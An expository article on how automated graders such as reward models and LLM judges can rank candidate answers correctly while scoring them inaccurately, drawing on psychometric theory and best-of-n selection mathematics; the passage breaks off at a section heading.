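# Rank accuracy and score accuracy in automated evaluators used for selection

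## Model-based graders and selection by score

A grader is a model that scores or compares candidate answers, usually ones that another language model wrote. When human judgment would cost too much or take too long, developers use graders to pick the best of several answers, filter training data, or decide whether an answer is good enough to send. A grader can fail by ranking answers in the wrong order. It can also rank them correctly but give them inaccurate scores, which does no harm for some purposes.

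Engineers often use the word "grader" more broadly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, counts unit tests and human experts as graders alongside models. A unit test returns only pass or fail, so its rank accuracy and score accuracy can differ little. Models score on a scale, as human raters do, so they can rank outputs correctly and still give them inaccurate scores.

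### Reward models, verifiers and judges

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from people's preferences, describes the usual design. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a score, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in each of which someone has marked the better answer. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* depends on their scores *r* like this:

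$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people prefer the first answer 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Training therefore leaves the zero point of the scale arbitrary. Because both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, the zero point can differ from one prompt to the next.

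A verifier, in the narrow sense, predicts the probability that an answer is correct. Its training data are single answers labeled right or wrong, not pairs. (Lambert calls this an outcome reward model; a process reward model does the same for each step of the reasoning.) A verifier's score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten answers with that score should be correct, whereas a reward model's score of 102 has no such interpretation.

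A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given instructions for grading. It reads the question, one or more answers and perhaps a list of criteria, then writes a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish three grading methods. The judge can score each answer alone on a scale from 1 to some maximum, score two answers seen together, or only pick the better of two. Many judges also write out their reasons, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as their main advantage over models that return only a number.

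The names for these graders overlap in practice. *FUSE* (2026) uses "verifier" for whatever scores the candidates for selection, typically an outside language model or a reward model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a grader that checks correctness in detail, and calls a grader that forms an overall opinion a judge, although its own verifier is also a prompted language model. How a score was produced matters much more than what the grader is called, because it determines whether the size of the score is meaningful.

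### Best-of-n selection

The simplest thing to do with a grader is to let it choose. Best-of-n selection draws *n* candidate answers to one prompt and returns the one that the grader scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as an algorithm of three lines:

1. Draw *n* answers to the prompt, independently, from the generating model.
2. Ask the grader for a score for each answer.
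3. Return the answer with the highest score.

If several answers share the highest score, the usual rule is to pick one of them at random. The scores are not needed after the third step, because they are used only to identify the top answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) accordingly find in *Whether or Where?* that the result depends on the scores only through their ranks.

Selection can work without scores. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout tournament in which graders compare two solutions at a time and vote on the winner, with each grader judging one aspect of quality. Choosing from eight candidates takes seven matches, and the graders never score a solution individually.

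The most familiar use is choosing which answer to show. Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of commercial chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use techniques from this family.

Developers also choose training data this way. In rejection sampling, which Meta used for its Llama 2 Chat models, they generate several answers to each of many prompts, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and train the model further on those. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. One rule keeps the top answer to every prompt, including an answer to the fifth prompt that scored only 0.6. Another rule keeps the five highest scores overall, which drops the fifth prompt and takes two answers to the third, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. If the grader had scored every answer to the third prompt 0.2 too high, the choices within each prompt would stay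 the same, but the 0.7 answer would be in the overall selection only because of the error. "Choosing the best by score" can therefore hide a comparison across prompts, which requires more accurate scores than ranking the answers to a single prompt.

The candidates can be short answers, but they can also be drafts, proposals, or whole attempts at a long task. Kwok and colleagues apply their grader to complete attempts by AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, in coding, medicine, and other fields. They calculate that choosing perfectly among all the attempts on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Nearly every task therefore has at least one successful attempt, and the remaining problem is to identify it.

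### Right order, wrong scores

Researchers check a grader by comparing its scores with reference scores that they treat as the truth, such as human ratings or correctness labels. Rank accuracy is how well the grader's order of the candidates matches their order by reference score. Score accuracy is how close the grader's scores are to the reference scores in value. A common measure of score accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the grader's scores and the reference scores.

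Here are three answers to one prompt, with two invented graders.

| | True quality | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Answer C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error | | about 0.38 | about 0.02 |
| Answer selected | | A (correct) | B (wrong) |

Q's mean squared error is about one-twentieth of P's, but Q is worse than random at selection. It picks an answer of quality 0.6, while a random pick among the three would average 0.67. P picks the best answer, even though its scores are far too low.

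An increasing transformation never reverses the order of two scores, and a strictly increasing one also creates no ties. P divides the true values by ten, which is strictly increasing, and multiplying by ten would restore them exactly. Rounding each of P's scores up to the next tenth is increasing but not strictly so, because all three become 0.1 and the choice among them is then random. No increasing transformation can correct Q's ranking, because it would have to raise 0.70 above 0.72.

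Small scoring errors can put candidates in the wrong order if the candidates are close enough in quality. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, and grader Q scores A 0.20 too low and B 0.12 too high. The errors add up to 0.32, just enough to rank B above A. If the answers had been 0.5 apart, the same errors would not have changed the order. If they had been 0.05 apart, much smaller errors could have reversed it, but the selected answer would have been only 0.05 worse than the other. Psychometricians, who met a similar problem with human raters long ago, distinguish relative error, which can change the order of the things measured, from absolute error, which also includes any shift common to all of them.

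Rank accuracy can also be measured in more than one way. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, reports how often a model scores the better of two answers higher and how often it scores the preferred answer above all the alternatives. The second measure is stricter because one mistake fails the whole item. Q gets two of its three pairs right but still fails the stricter test. Theorists have often preferred score accuracy. Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its mean squared error, but they grant that this may not be the tightest notion of error, so their bounds may be conservative.

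Real graders come apart in the same way, if less dramatically. Wang and colleagues tried several methods of turning GPT-4o's raw output into a preference between two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts, two of the methods had the same accuracy, 83.2%, but mean squared errors of 0.097 and 0.118. (The comparison is not quite clean: the accuracy covers only the pairs on which the human judges were unanimous, and the error covers all of them.)

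Training can also improve score accuracy without improving rank accuracy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scores two answers for helpfulness and says which is better. Its training rewarded correct rankings and separately penalized the distance between the judge's scores and the true ones. That distance kept shrinking after ranking accuracy stopped improving. This may be partly because, in 78% of the groups of sampled verdicts, every verdict chose the same answer, so all the verdicts in a group earned the same ranking reward, while their distance penalties could still differ.

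### Two meanings of calibration

People who want a grader's scores to be right often say that they want it calibrated. The word covers two different properties. Write *R* for an answer's true quality and *S* for its score. A grader is calibrated, in the sense that forecasters give the word, if the answers with score *s* have an average true quality of *s*:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = s$$

Gather every answer that scored 0.7, and their true qualities average 0.7. The other property turns this round. A grader is unbiased at each level of quality if the answers of true quality *r* receive an average score of *r*:

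$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid R = r] = r$$

Gather every answer whose true quality is 0.7, and their scores average 0.7.

When scores are noisy, answers whose scores were raised by the noise are overrepresented among the highest scorers. The true quality of high-scoring answers is therefore lower, on average, than their scores, even if the grader errs upward and downward equally often. For example, suppose half of all answers have quality 0.4 and half have quality 0.6, and the grader adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. The average score is correct at both quality levels, but every answer that scores 0.7 has a true quality of 0.6.

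People who use a grader see its score and want to infer the true score, so they usually need calibration in the forecasters' sense, and the word "calibration" without a qualifier is best reserved for that property. Engineers also use the word for the adjustment that produces this property, such as a fitted curve that replaces each raw score with the average reference score of the answers that received it.

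Unbiasedness is useful for a different purpose, measuring how much of a real difference appears in the grader's scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both. For every 0.1 increase in the reference score, GPT-5's score rose by only 0.018 on average, whereas an unbiased judge's score would have risen by the full 0.1. This shrinkage does not harm selection on its own (grader P shrinks differences even more), but it does when noise has not shrunk along with the signal.

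A well-calibrated grader can still be bad at choosing the best answer. One that gave all three answers in the table their average quality, 0.67, would be perfectly calibrated on them, with a mean squared error of only 0.03, but useless for choosing among them. P, by contrast, is badly miscalibrated but chooses without a mistake. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) examined reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that those whose confidence in their first choice was well calibrated also tended to choose accurately, though the correlation was imperfect and a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

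A claim that a grader is "well calibrated" therefore needs checking, because the term has different meanings. In *WildReward* (2026), it means that the model's confidence in a choice between two answers matches how often the choice is right. This is the forecasters' sense, applied to comparisons instead of scores. Kwok and colleagues call finer-grained scores better calibrated because they separate correct attempts from incorrect ones more reliably, which is closer to rank accuracy. Anthropic's guide recommends calibrating model-based graders against human ones but doesn't specify whether the two should agree on the order or on the scores.

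OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature that the company is now withdrawing, advises developers to check that the grader's scores put answers in the same order as experts' rankings. The feature also lets developers set a pass threshold. Grader P would pass the check on order, but with a threshold of 0.4 it would reject all three answers in the table, all of which should pass. Grader Q would fail the check on order but correctly pass all three. Which uses of a grader need only the order of the candidates, and which need the values of their scores?

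## Relative and absolute error in psychometrics

In educational testing, the psychologist Robert Glaser distinguished norm-referenced from criterion-referenced tests in his 1963 article *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*. A norm-referenced test compares people with one another, as when a university uses an entrance exam to admit its 200 best applicants. A criterion-referenced test compares each person with a standard. Driving examiners, for example, judge whether each learner can drive safely, and in principle everyone could pass.

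The same exam can be used to rank students and to decide who passes, but an error that seriously affects one use may not affect the other. If a strict examiner takes five marks off every script, the best student still comes first, but some students who should have passed fail. Best-of-n selection is norm-referenced because the candidates compete only with each other, while checking an answer against a pass mark is criterion-referenced.

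### Splitting a rating into parts

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed in *Theory of Generalizability* (1963), divides that error by source, such as the raters, the test questions or the day of the test.

In the simplest design every rater scores every person once. Psychometricians call such a design crossed. The score that rater *r* gives to person *p* then has four parts:

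$$X_{pr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_r + \nu_{pr}$$

μ is the average over all persons and raters. The person part, ν<sub>p</sub>, is how far this person's average across all raters is above or below μ. The rater part, ν<sub>r</sub>, is the rater's leniency, which is negative for a severe rater. The person-by-rater part, ν<sub>pr</sub>, is everything else, which includes this rater's particular liking for this person's work and any noise that a second reading would not reproduce. These two can't be separated with only one reading per rater. "Person" is the traditional name for whatever the raters are measuring, which could also be an essay or a candidate answer.

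Each part varies, and its variance says how much it matters. Suppose that *n<sub>r</sub>* raters score everyone and the tester averages their scores. The relative error variance contains only the person-by-rater part:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r}$$

The absolute error variance adds the differences in leniency:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r}$$

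Each error variance has its own reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between persons. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error, and the index of dependability uses absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

A variance cannot be negative, so absolute error is never smaller than relative error. For a given design, therefore, Φ can never exceed Eρ², and the two are equal only if all raters are equally lenient. (Estimates from small samples occasionally break the rule, because the estimated rater variance can come out below zero.)

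### A worked example

Two raters score the same four essays out of ten.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Essay B | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Essay C | 7 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Essay D | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Rater's average | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

Both raters put the essays in the same order, but rater 2 is three points harsher on average. An analysis of variance of the table gives three mean squares: 7.67 for essays, 18 for raters and 0.33 for the residual. The variance for essays is (7.67 − 0.33) / 2, or 3.67, where 2 is the number of raters. The variance for raters is (18 − 0.33) / 4, or 4.42, where 4 is the number of essays. The person-by-rater variance is the residual mean square, 0.33.

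| | One rater | Average of two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error variance | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Absolute error variance | 4.75 | 2.38 |
| Generalizability coefficient, Eρ² | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Index of dependability, Φ | 0.44 | 0.61 |

One rater is enough to order these essays well. Nobody should trust one rater's number as a statement of how good an essay is, because a different rater might have given it three points more or less. By the same formulas it would take 15 such raters to bring Φ up to the 0.92 that a single rater already reaches on Eρ². (In practice two raters are far too few to estimate rater variance. The 4.42 rests on a single difference between two averages.)

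### Severity cancels only if the candidates share their raters

Take two essays, 1 and 2, which the same rater *r* has scored, and subtract one score from the other:

$$X_{1r} - X_{2r} = (\nu_1 - \nu_2) + (\nu_{1r} - \nu_{2r})$$

The rater's leniency was in both scores, so it has gone. If rater *r* scored essay 1 and rater *s* scored essay 2, it stays:

$$X_{1r} - X_{2s} = (\nu_1 - \nu_2) + (\nu_r - \nu_s) + (\nu_{1r} - \nu_{2s})$$

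In the example, suppose rater 1 had read only essays C and D, and rater 2 only A and B. The scores would have been 7 for C, 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for D. Essay C would rank first, although both raters rank it third of the four. The error in the difference between two essays has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points when the same rater scores both, and about 3.1 points when different raters score them. The larger figure exceeds the 2.5-point difference between the average scores of essays A and C.

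Psychometricians call a design nested if each person has raters of his or her own. Rater variance then belongs to the relative error too, and the distinction between the two kinds of error disappears:

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r}$$

A single grader that scores all *n* candidates in the same way is a shared rater, so its severity doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. Differences in severity become a problem when a developer pools candidates scored by different graders.

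Only a constant shift cancels like this. If one rater gives four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the orders are identical, but the gap between the raters grows with the quality of the essay. The additive model assigns that growth to the person-by-rater part, so Eρ² for a single rater is 0.80 instead of 1. Relative error is the only part of the error that can change the order, but some of it may come from a difference in how widely the raters spread their marks, which leaves the order unchanged. A high generalizability coefficient is good evidence that raters agree on the order, but if the coefficient is middling, the ranks have to be compared to find out.

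### Two intraclass correlations

Many researchers encounter the same distinction as a choice between two forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC), a family of coefficients for agreement between raters. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss classified its variants in *Intraclass Correlations* (1979). The consistency form for a single rater divides person variance by the sum of person variance and person-by-rater variance, so it equals Eρ² with one rater. The absolute-agreement form adds rater variance to the denominator, so it equals Φ with one rater. For the four essays, the consistency ICC is 0.92 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.44. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the form, readers can't tell which one was used.

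In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) chose the absolute-agreement form to study language-model judges, because a benchmark needs its judges to give an answer the same score, not just rank answers the same way. This is a good reason for a benchmark, but consistency is the better measure for choosing the best of several answers scored by one grader, because the absolute form would penalize the grader for a severity that does not affect the choice.

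### Cronbach's components of accuracy

Reliability coefficients compare raters with each other. Cronbach had earlier examined how to compare a judge with the truth, in *Processes Affecting Scores on "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1955). Psychologists at the time measured how well people understood others by asking them to predict how others would fill in a questionnaire, then adding up the squared differences between the predictions and the real answers. Cronbach showed that this total mixes four separate abilities. They carry over to a grader that scores several answers on several criteria, such as clarity and factual accuracy:

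- *Elevation* is whether the grader's overall average is right.
- *Differential elevation* is whether it knows which answers are better overall.
- *Stereotype accuracy* is whether it knows which criteria answers in general do well on. For example, most answers may be clear but careless with facts.
- *Differential accuracy* is whether it knows the particular strengths of each answer, beyond what the answer's overall quality and the usual profile would suggest.

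If the best answer is the one with the highest average over the criteria, only differential elevation matters for choosing it. Cronbach also separated the spread of a judge's predictions from their correlation with the truth. With one overall score per answer, the mean squared error divides exactly into a part for level, a part for spread and a part for imperfect correlation:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{S} - \bar{R})^2 + (s_S - s_R)^2 + 2\,s_S\,s_R\,(1 - \rho)$$

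Here *s* is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between the scores *S* and the true qualities *R*. The errors of P and Q, the hypothetical graders that scored three answers of quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, break down as follows.

| Part of the mean squared error | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.360 | 0.001 |
| Spread | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.383 | 0.018 |

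Errors of level and spread cannot reverse the order of two answers, and P makes only these errors. Q's total error is much smaller, but about two-thirds of it comes from imperfect correlation, which led Q to rank answer B above answer A.

### Language models as raters

How much language models differ in severity depends heavily on what they have to grade and with what guidance. Lin had six inexpensive model configurations grade one another's answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, using rubrics that nearly always included an official answer or detailed criteria. Which answer a judge was grading explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, which judge was grading explained 0.2%, and the interaction of the two explained 4.3%. Those shares imply a relative coefficient of 0.957 and an absolute one of 0.955, so on these exams the choice between the two forms of ICC makes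 almost no difference. (The 95.6% covers answers to all 24 questions, so part of it presumably reflects some questions being easier than others, which is no help in choosing among answers to the same question.)

The agreement depended on the official answers. When Lin removed only the criteria from twelve of the questions, the ICC barely changed, at 0.888 compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. Removing the official answers as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. The rise alone would not have changed the order, but the judges also became worse at telling the answers apart, and the typical spread between writers shrank to 68% of its full-rubric value.

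Essay raters disagree more. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two trained human raters and seven language models score 120 essays by 30 university students of Chinese. The humans' scores tended to be higher and more consistent than the models'. If the same raters score every essay, the models' harshness would not affect the ranking, but their inconsistency could. Human scores were more reliable overall, though the models did reasonably well on some tasks, especially story narration. Combining human and model scores improved reliability.

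Other researchers measure severity directly with the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each rater a severity parameter and each writer an ability parameter. If the raters have enough essays in common, the analyst can correct for severity even when not every rater has read every essay. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, used this method and found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on English essays, so models do not always grade harshly. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compares ten models with human experts and describes the evidence about which models have the weakest rater effects as still limited.

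#### A gap that algebra guarantees

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, summarize a larger study of human, GPT and Claude essay raters, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Raters in Large-Scale Writing Assessments* (2025). By their account, its coefficients were consistently higher for relative decisions than for absolute ones, so the human and model raters agreed on order but not on scale. But for a given design the relative coefficient can never be lower than the absolute one, so only the size of the gap shows whether raters share a scale. A gap of 0.002, as in Lin's exam data, means that they do, while a gap of 0.48, as for the two raters in the worked example, means that they don't. The more useful result in the summary is that one or two raters per group gave acceptable reliability for relative decisions.

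Singh and colleagues see the same pattern in their data, 242 customer-service conversations that humans, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored on a range of metrics. But they correlate each metric's average over many conversations. In the retail conversations, the correlation between human and model averages across ten metrics was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In the telecom conversations, it was only 0.30 and 0.59. These figures measure something close to Cronbach's stereotype accuracy. A judge could know that agents tend to be efficient and bad at recovering from speech-recognition errors without being able to tell which of two conversations went better.

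#### Coefficients depend on the candidates

Person variance is in the numerator of every coefficient above, so reliability falls when the things measured are nearly alike, even if the raters are just as careful. On the six exam questions whose sources published no rubric, Lin found an ICC of 0.466, against 0.94 or more on the others. The judges disagreed no more about these answers than about answers to the questions with many-level rubrics, but the answers' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.043, about a fifth of the usual spread. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the same explanation for its one low coefficient, 0.60 on a safety dimension where almost every model scored near the top.

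A grader's reliability depends on what it is grading. A grader that ranks a varied set of student essays reliably may do badly on eight attempts by one strong model at one problem. Some of those ranking mistakes will do little harm because the candidates are so similar. But if the grader gives good and bad answers nearly the same scores, the mistakes do real harm, and the low coefficient alone does not show this.

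#### What repeated grading can't remove

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies generalizability theory to benchmarks on which a language-model judge scores competing systems, a system being a model with a particular prompt setup. The study covers 350,000 judgments. Its relative error variance has a term for each interaction that involves the system (*s*), with items (*i*), meaning the benchmark's questions, and judges (*j*):

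$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

The last term is noise between the *n<sub>r</sub>* repeated gradings. Judge severity has no term because the same judges grade every system. A judge's tendency to favor some systems over others, σ²<sub>sj</sub>, remains and is divided only by the number of judges. As the number of items grows, the reliability of a single judge therefore approaches a ceiling of σ²<sub>s</sub> / (σ²<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>sj</sub>).

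On MT-Bench the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges. It rose to 0.80 when Anand dropped three extra judges, one of them deliberately weak, leaving only the six current models. The ceiling exists whichever judges are included, but its height depends a good deal on that choice. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 items to match what two judges achieved with 30.

The same lesson applies to best-of-n selection, although it has only candidates and graders, with no items to average over. Averaging ten scores from one grader reduces the noise but not the grader's own biases. A second grader can offset some of those biases if it doesn't share them. Stored results can also hide the noise. In Anand's first attempt to measure it, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were copies that the software had saved from the first run, which made the judges look perfectly self-consistent.

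A study with one judge and one prompt cannot isolate the judge's contribution because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, such data contain no variance between scorers. The judge's errors merge with the differences between responses and between rubric items, so a reliability coefficient that seems to describe the judge may describe the set of responses instead.

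#### Changing the prompt

One way to supply the missing variance is to treat different grading prompts as different raters. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, using solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, graded each solution with three prompts: one for a score from 1 to 10, one for a score on a proof-grading scale from 0 to 7, and one for a verdict only on whether the solution was correct. Although the scales differed, the order of the solutions hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, ranged from 0.912 to 0.961 between pairs of prompts.

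That is strong evidence that the wording of a prompt can shift the scale while leaving the ranking mostly unchanged. However, Son and colleagues averaged 64 gradings per solution and prompt, which removes most of the random noise, so two single gradings would agree less. They also do not say whether they ranked solutions within each problem or across all of them. If they ranked across all problems, the prompts could agree largely because some problems had better solutions than others.

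Agreement between prompts or between judges also does not show that the shared ranking is correct. If every grader overrates polished writing, generalizability theory treats the effect of polish as a real difference between candidates, and reliability goes up. In the same mathematics study, about half the solutions to each problem were correct. GPT-OSS-120B ranked a correct solution first only 67% of the time, even though its rankings under the three prompts agreed closely.

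## Picking the highest-scored candidate

Suppose a grader gives *n* candidates the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, and someone applies the same strictly increasing function *h* to every score. Then *h*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) > *h*(*s*<sub>j</sub>) exactly when *s*<sub>i</sub> > *s*<sub>j</sub>, so the same candidate or candidates have the highest score before and after. Best-of-n selection therefore returns the same candidate when there is a single top scorer, and when several tie for first, a random tie-break gives each the same chance as before.

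The function may differ from one prompt to the next, because answers to different prompts never compete. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model therefore does no harm here, and when Landesberg recalibrated a judge's scores, the selections hardly changed. The proof does need five conditions:

- *Every candidate gets the same transformation.* A bonus for short answers can change the order, and so can a harsher grader for half of the candidates.
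- *The transformation creates no new ties.* Rounding creates them, and so can a computer. The logistic function is strictly increasing on paper, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it turns scores of 20 and 25 into exactly 1.
- *Each candidate has one score.* If a developer averages several scores per candidate, transforming them before averaging can change the winner. Scores of 2 and 8 have a lower average than scores of 5 and 6, but their squares have a higher one.
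- *The developer fixes n in advance.* A rule that keeps drawing answers until one scores above 0.8 will stop sooner if all the scores go up.
- *The system always returns an answer.* If it declines to answer when the top score is below 0.5, halving the scores makes it decline more often.

### Order consistency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, drew a conclusion from this about how to train graders. A reward model exists to find good answers, so in their view it is enough to learn the true reward "up to a monotonic transformation". They ask that the learned reward *r̂* and the true reward *r* satisfy one condition for any two distinct pairs of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*:

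$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\,\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive only if both differences have the same sign, which means the learned reward puts the two answers in their true order. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. A model that orders every pair of answers correctly is a strictly increasing function of the true reward, so it always selects the best candidate.

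"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" compares picking the highest-scored answer with ordinary classification, where engineers use overconfident neural networks because they pick the right class. The Bradley–Terry model has the harder task of estimating a calibrated probability that a person will prefer one answer to another. The paper's alternative is a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the classifier's raw output used as the score. Based on more than 12,000 runs, the paper reports that this works as a substitute for the Bradley–Terry model.

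Their condition is stricter than best-of-n selection requires. It covers answers to different prompts and pairs of poor candidates that won't be chosen. Correct selection only requires the evaluator to score the best answer to each prompt above the other candidates for that prompt.

Learning the true order from training data is harder, because annotators make mistakes. Sun and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, a model that nearly always agrees with the annotators will also mostly agree with the true order. With one reasonable setting of the theorem's constants (ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1), the model must match the annotators on 99.5% of pairs, and the annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Even then, the theorem guarantees the true order on no more than 70% of pairs. In the paper's numerical examples, annotators label only 67% to 84% of pairs correctly.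 The argument that order is enough looks sound, but the proof that training will produce the true order covers few realistic cases.

### The gain when quality and scores are normal

How much is an imperfect order worth? There is a simple answer if, among the answers to one prompt, true quality and score are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter. Write *Z* for the score after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. True quality is then

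$$R = \mu + \rho\,\sigma_R\,Z + \text{noise}$$

where μ is the average quality, σ<sub>R</sub> its standard deviation and ρ the correlation between quality and score. The noise averages zero and is independent of *Z*. Selection acts only on *Z*, so the noise in the chosen answer still averages zero, and the expected gain over a random choice is

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma_R \times e_n$$

Here *e*<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* independent standard normal numbers.

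| *n* | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*<sub>n</sub> | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the correlation ρ is 0.5. Choosing the highest-scored of 16 candidates then gains 0.089 on average over random choice, while a perfect grader would gain 0.177. The grader's recovery is the first gain divided by the second, and in this model it equals ρ at every *n*. Going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the gain by about a third. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.66 would do the same without drawing more answers. If the candidates are nearly alike, σ<sub>R</sub> is small and even an excellent grader gains little.

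If the grader's scores and the candidates' true quality are jointly normal, their correlation ρ determines how well the grader orders candidates. The grader puts two random candidates in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two-thirds when ρ is 0.5. The joint normality assumption matters because a nonlinear rescaling of the scores can change the correlation even when it preserves their order.

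That link does not hold without normality. For example, if quality *R* is standard normal and the grader's score is *e*<sup>2R</sup>, the score strictly increases with quality, so the grader always selects the best candidate. But the correlation between score and quality is only 0.27, because a few enormous scores dominate the calculation. The formula would therefore predict that the grader recovers about a quarter of the possible gain, although it recovers all of it.

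### Right or wrong answers: the ROC curve

Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, so true quality has only two values and the normal model doesn't fit. The usual tool for such tasks is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory.

For a given prompt, *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Suppose we accept every answer that scores at or above some cutoff. The true positive rate, *T*, is the share of correct answers that are accepted, and the false positive rate, *F*, is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. As the cutoff falls from above the highest score to below the lowest, the point (*F*, *T*) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and traces the ROC curve. A strictly increasing change of scale keeps the answers in the same order, so the curve stays the same. The area under the curve is the probability that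 a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, showed that this curve and *p* together determine the accuracy of best-of-n selection exactly. If no two scores tie, the result takes a few steps to derive:

1. Selection fails when a wrong candidate outscores all the others. Any particular candidate is wrong with probability 1 − *p*.
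2. Let *F* be the share of wrong answers that score above this wrong candidate. *F* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A share *T*(*F*) of the correct answers also scores above it.
3. Another random candidate therefore scores below it with probability ψ(*F*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *T*(*F*)).
4. All *n* − 1 others score below it with probability ψ(*F*)<sup>n−1</sup>. Averaging over *F*, and adding up over the *n* candidates that could be the winner, gives the probability of failure.

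The accuracy is what remains:

$$A_n = 1 - n(1-p)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{\,n-1}\,dF$$

The formula does not use the sizes of the scores. With a perfect grader, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, the probability that at least one candidate is correct. For two candidates, the gain over a single random answer is *p*(1 − *p*)(2 × area − 1), where area is the area under the curve. If 30% of answers are correct and the area is 0.8, choosing the higher-scored of two candidates raises accuracy from 30% to about 43%.

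Dorner and colleagues tested the formula with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few problems, and other models scored every answer from 0 to 10. The formula's predictions closely matched the results of simulated best-of-n selection. However, they estimated the curve from the same answers they used in the simulation, so the match is stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that accuracy can be forecast from a small sample.

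### What happens at large n

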